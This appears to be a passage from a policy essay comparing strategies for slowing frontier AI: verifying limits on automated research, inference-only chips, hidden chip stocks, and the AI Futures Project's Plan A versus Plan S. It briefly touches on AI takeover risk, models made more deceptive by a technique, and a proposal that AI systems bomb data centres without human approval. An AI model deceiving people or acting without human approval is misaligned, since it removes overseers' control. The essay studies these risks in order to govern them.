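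Many customers would object to monitoring. Some have contracts under which the AI company keeps no record of their requests, and Dean and Larsen's system stores no transcripts of work done under those contracts. A government could require every customer to accept monitoring, but some, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to refuse.

Research inside an AI company is easier to supervise. OpenAI stopped tool-using inference for its most capable models in September, so a company can evidently choose to switch off its own best agents. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with permission to read staff messages, code and records of computing use. These inspectors could probably verify a ban on autonomous AI research or a limit on post-training, because they would see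 who had started each job and why.

This kind of inspection also makes it possible to pause a particular research workload, as Chan and colleagues suggest, without stopping everything else. Inspectors could allow agents to fix security faults but forbid them to run experiments on new training methods. The borderline cases would be the same ones that make safety research hard to separate from capability research. The rule would also have to cover research a company buys from outside, or inspectors would see only part of the company's research.

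### What safety research would lose

Safety researchers use the same models and chips as everyone else, so the rules that are easiest to check tend to restrict them too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares two kinds of pause. In the simpler one, all compute goes to inference, so safety research gets no dedicated compute, and inspectors need to confirm only that nobody is training or improving a model. In the other, the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research, and inspectors have to confirm that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the safety teams are really working on safety.

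The second version is clearly better if inspectors can enforce it. A pause is meant to give safety researchers more time, which is much less useful if they can't run experiments. But people might be tempted to divert the extra compute to capability research, so this version needs close inspection, which makes a pause harder to negotiate.

Inference-only chips would limit some kinds of safety research more than others. Researchers could still prompt an approved model, look for dangerous behaviour and test the software that monitors it. They couldn't retrain the model to see whether a fault disappeared, except in a scientific preserve. If a manufacturer had etched the weights into the chip, the owner couldn't correct a fault in them either.

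The HC1 partly avoids this problem because it has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Adapters could correct some faults after the chip has left the factory. They could also make a model better at AI research, so a system for approving models would have to cover adapters too.

### Other costs

Halting production of general AI chips would affect people who have nothing to do with frontier models. *we need a hardware moratorium now*, which supports a full halt on new chips for AI training clusters, concedes that the same chips also serve scientific computing, weather models and medical imaging. A hardwired pause would do less damage because it keeps inference cheap and could give scientists access to the preserves. Larger preserves would reduce the damage further but would also leave more room for capability research.

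Companies with government-approved models would have an advantage, since nobody could train a competing model. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that these companies could become monopolies unless regulators stopped them from exploiting that advantage. A compute budget has a milder version of this problem. Every company could still train models, but a company with five times as much compute as its rival would also have five times the research budget.

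A country that limited its own companies first would give up part of its lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. It expects that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese companies would have less to copy if American progress slowed, and they lack the compute for further steps in capability, each of which takes several times as much as the last.

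### The chips already sold

Any limit on new chips leaves the old ones in place at first. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, co-wrote the working paper and campaigns for a pause. Fithian's reason for this optimism is that AI chips are expensive equipment and leave records when companies buy them, sell them and deduct them from their taxes. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare.

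If the world had 20 million comparable chips, a system that covered 99% of them would leave out 200,000, and one that covered 99.9% would leave out 20,000. By Fithian's estimate for Astra, 200,000 chips could repeat that run in two to three months, while 20,000 would need about two years. These are upper limits on what the missing chips could do, because they would have many different owners.

Chips that inspectors don't know about would undermine a limit on research by existing models more than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that inference takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident about what models were doing only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. A thousand chips are almost useless for training a frontier model but could run a sizeable team of AI models doing research. That team would lack the chips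 for large experiments, which is another reason to expect limits on experiments to work better than limits on what models write.

The old chips also affect how safe a long agreement is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that breaks the agreement can reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. Under a compute budget or a retrofit, each new data centre adds to this risk, because its owner could switch it back to training. Under a hardwired pause, new chips don't add to the risk, and retiring the old ones reduces it.

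In the meantime, governments would have to monitor the older chips with tools that aren't ready. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty, as presented on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't be sure enough how they are being used. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because doing so also ends the economic benefits of inference. A government that starts a pause before verification works may have to choose between trusting its rival and taking existing AI services away from its own citizens.

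## Is it safer to hold back computing power or algorithms?

Holding back computing power is probably the safer first step, because governments can count chips and can allow more later. But a limit on chips that begins only when AI can automate research might gain just a few years, and it would make any hidden stock of chips more important. In Plan A (July 2026), the AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite, letting the supply of chips grow under inspection while holding back algorithms.

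### Plan A, its variant and Plan S

Plan A is what the scenario's authors think governments should do, not what they expect. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China decide to slow down. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. Both countries license all sales of new AI chips and send auditors to the few companies that design and make them.
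2. They trace the existing chips through power use and sales records.
3. They move nearly all chips into secure data centres that the other country can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the best human experts.

According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI capabilities then stay almost level from about 2035 while people and AI systems work on alignment. Around 2040, people hand some control to AI systems they have come to trust. Rodriguez and Cox add that each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator.

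Companies would have to publish their algorithm research, and an international consortium would decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Some algorithmic progress would continue, but most gains in capability would come from more chips.

The main variant comes from a staff member at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. This person worked on the scenario for months but prefers what they call "Plan A*", which heavily restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms advance slowly. Plan S, which the scenario describes more briefly, would shut down AI development.

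| | Chips | Algorithms | Time it might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Grow about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040 | Regulators slow them, companies publish them | 10 years |
| Plan A* | Governments heavily restrict supply | Advance slowly | 15 to 30 years |
| Plan S | Stop growing, and governments might destroy the factories | Stop, as far as governments can enforce it | More than 25 years |

### Why let the chips grow?

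One argument for holding back algorithms rather than computing power is that a secret project can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre. In the discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says that limiting leaks of algorithms is one of the main reasons it prefers to raise capabilities with computing power.

Chips are also easier to destroy than knowledge if the agreement collapses, and Plan A relies on that.

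More computing power may also produce safer AI than better algorithms would. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that developers with plenty of chips can use very large models that reason in readable text. With fewer chips, they might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. He considers this a big advantage of Plan A, although he criticises the plan on other grounds.

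Finally, chips let society benefit from AI during the slowdown. In the scenario, Americans receive a dividend tied to computing power, and it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A 64-fold rise in two years is hard to take seriously as a forecast. But the general point holds even if growth is much lower, because a country that restricts chips gives up the medical research and other work that AI could have done on them.

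### What one good algorithm could do with all those chips

The same chips would be dangerous if someone used them to break the agreement. In Plan A, the world's stock of computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033. One percent of the 2033 stock would therefore about equal the entire 2030 stock, and a country that secretly diverted that much could do a great deal of harm without a better algorithm. If someone also found a method ten times as efficient, the full 2033 stock would have about 1,000 times the effective power of the 2030 stock, compared with 10 times if the number of chips had been frozen in 2030.

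Davidson calls this growing stock "dry tinder". He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without Plan A, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the agreement broke down in 2040, after another 100-fold growth in chips, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and would take less than a day.

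These figures depend heavily on the estimated effect of a tenfold change. The project's 80% interval for that effect is 3.5 to 8, which gives a speed-up of 12 to 64 times in 2033 and 150 to about 4,100 times in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also objects that some work takes time however many chips there are. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, nobody can learn from them sooner. An explosion within a day is therefore hard to believe, but one that took a month or two could still be too fast for governments to stop.

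Plan A's defence is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country.

Davidson doubts that this threat would work. A country would have to detect cheating and destroy the cheat's data centres almost immediately, because within a few days the cheat could finish an intelligence explosion or copy its model and algorithms elsewhere. The country would also have to be willing to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both countries would still have some chips in storage, but China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries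 would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

### Would restricting chips be easier to reverse?

Davidson leans towards banning new chips and factories at first and raising capabilities slowly through software. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but thinks this one keeps more options open. If better algorithms turned out to be hard to align, governments could let companies build more data centres. But if a government started with Plan A and then stopped believing the threat of destruction would work, it would have to destroy enormously valuable property.

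This is a strong argument, but it leaves out that researchers can't undo the discovery of algorithms during the restriction, and those algorithms make every chip built afterwards more powerful. If software efficiency tripled every two years instead of every year, it would still grow 243-fold in ten years, and even doubling the number of chips would then have a much larger effect than it does today. Governments that restricted chips first would therefore have to add them back slowly.

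Controlling chips is still easier than controlling research. One commenter on the scenario imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. The AI also turns out to be subtly smarter, and the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the method. By the time American regulators raise the matter, European and American companies have copied it. A month later, evidence appears that the technique makes models more deceptive, and the president has to persuade other leaders to abandon a technique their companies already use.

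The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but thinks governments can control physical objects such as chips and factories. That seems right, because dangerous research is hard to define and hard to detect when AI agents do it.

### The chips nobody can find

Hidden chips matter more when there are fewer legal ones. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be as effective as today's whole stock if algorithms became 67 times as efficient (1/0.015). That would take 3.8 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 2.3 years if it grew sixfold each year.

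The calculation is a useful warning, but the answer changes a lot with what the hidden chips have to match and who has them:

| Hidden chips and what they have to match | Gain needed | Years at 3-fold a year | Years at 6-fold a year | Years at a quarter of the 3-fold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of all chips, to match the whole stock | 67 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 1.5% of all chips, to match a company with a tenth of the stock | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 7 |
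| 500,000 chips, to match a stock of 200 million | 400 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 22 |

The second row matters because no single company uses every chip in the world, so a hidden project could match a leading company much sooner. But the missing 1.5% probably wouldn't all belong to one project. The third row uses the scenario's own figures for a secret Chinese project (500,000 H100-equivalent chips) and for the world's stock at the start of 2029.

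Hidden chips also wear out. If half of them failed every five years and the project couldn't replace them, the wait would grow from 3.8 years to 4.4. At a quarter of the threefold pace, it would double from 15 years to about 31, because failures would cancel half of the slower gain.

The calculation also equates effective computing power with capability. The chips might be split among many small clusters that can't train one model together, and methods that depend on scale would help those clusters less. But a secret project wouldn't need today's whole stock to do damage, since it could start from a copy of the best existing model.

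According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One reader couldn't see why, since the agreement begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress and a hidden project would have far less of it. This answer fits the last column of the table much better than the two before it, so the estimate of more than a decade depends on regulators slowing algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project sees about a 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

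Under Plan A, the monitored stock of chips also outgrows the hidden one, so hidden chips that were 1.5% of the stock in 2030 would be about 0.015% of it by 2033. The monitored stock would not grow like this under Plan S. The AI Futures Project describes a possible 2040 in which negotiations over how to restart AI development are still unfinished. In that scenario, a secret project with 100,000 chips has made algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

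A supporter of Plan S replies that governments afraid enough to destroy their own chip factories wouldn't want a secret project, and estimates that spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding one. The supporter adds that even an undetected AI would have fewer robots and data centres to take over than in Plan A. This last argument is persuasive, but the first is weaker because a government could fear AI and still fear a rival's secret project more.

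### Should everyone see the research?

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A's publication rule as the main way its regulators would decide what to regulate. If every company's methods are public, no company can build a secret lead, and independent researchers can warn about a dangerous technique before anyone uses it on a large scale.

Everyone, including a hidden project, would also learn the better algorithm. Suppose such a project has 1.5% of the world's chips and, generously, as much research labour as everyone else. In the AI Futures Model, research effort rises with experiment compute to the power 0.40, so the project would have about 19% of the outside world's research effort. If the outside world's algorithms improved threefold a year, the project would take about 20 years to gain a factor of 67 if it had to make all its own discoveries, but 3.8 years if it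 could read everyone else's.

That applies the rule to changes far larger than the moderate ones it describes, and spies would narrow the difference. But it shows that publication could eliminate most of the delay that scarce chips provide. Regulators could compensate by slowing public research. Even with full publication, the 67-fold gain would take 15 years if they cut the pace of research to a quarter of its usual rate, but under eight if they only halved it.

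Requiring companies to publish their discoveries might itself slow research, because they would have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can use at once. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage. Critics answer that being first is still valuable and that researchers like to publish, so the rule could help companies recruit them. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, found the point about researchers compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, according to a commenter whose podcast he appeared on.

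Other drawbacks would outlast the agreement, because a government that ends a publication rule can't take back what companies have already published. Anyone could apply the newly published methods to models whose weights are already public. If the agreement collapsed, many companies would know how to build superintelligence, rather than perhaps one or two. Forethought is particularly worried that China would catch up in both algorithms and chips and could then win a race.

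It seems safer to start with a narrower rule, under which companies would publish safety results and efficiency measurements but show their methods only to inspectors. The public would still get much of the warning, and a hidden project would have to steal the details. The inspecting governments would share a secret, which is also a problem with publication limits, but they could move to full publication later.

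### How much time would each strategy gain?

The Lightcone employee gives no calculation for the estimate of 15 to 30 years, and says only that it would hold in many possible worlds. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, freezing all computing power as late as 2029 delays superintelligence by only about four years, though an earlier freeze delays it longer.

The higher estimate is more plausible if governments start early or if the stock of chips shrinks as old ones fail. It also fits *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* better, because that paper's model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If automated research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, Plan A* would probably gain much less.

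Plan S would last only as long as the agreement, unless governments also dismantled the chip industry. One commenter proposes destroying many of the existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that print chips, and dispersing the engineers who know how to build them. The commenter expects rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the agreement.

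China's attempt to build its own advanced chip-printing machine gives some support for this. Another commenter dates the effort to about 2019 and cites reports of a prototype in 2025 and a target of working chips by 2028. On that schedule, the effort would take about nine years with help from former ASML engineers. But governments rebuilding a known technology in an emergency might go faster.

Dismantling would matter most if agreements tend not to last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that Plan A's agreement dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50%. At those odds, what remains after a collapse matters at least as much as how well each plan works until then. Plan A would leave thousands of times as many chips as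 in 2030 unless the threat of destruction worked, while a dismantled industry would leave few.

### What the authors and their critics doubt

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the "least bad" plan it knows of, but admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. *Additional research for Plan A* says that Plan S might be better, that dismantling the chip industry might be at least as good, and that the Lightcone variant is one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A. The project recommends Plan A over Plan S mainly because it expects a complete shutdown to be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

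Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many outside responses. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who study alignment with the help of AI are likely to settle on wrong answers. But he doesn't think trying it would necessarily be fatal, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. That switch would be harder if Plan A had already filled the world with data centres.

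The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks controls on computing and research would lead to authoritarian government and violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Alexander rejects Naam's criticism in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. His defence works better for tracking chips than for forcing every company to publish its research, which restricts what companies may keep private.

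Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks the disagreement is mainly about how soon superintelligence could arrive. He would oppose a plan like this if AI were an ordinary technology and lean towards it if superintelligence were likely by 2030, but he doesn't know which is true. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Zvi likes the idea but doubts anyone would keep to the agreement, since AI has already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction. Unemployment could also rise too late to be a useful trigger for limiting chips, because companies may buy the chips and automate their own research well before AI replaces a quarter of the workforce.
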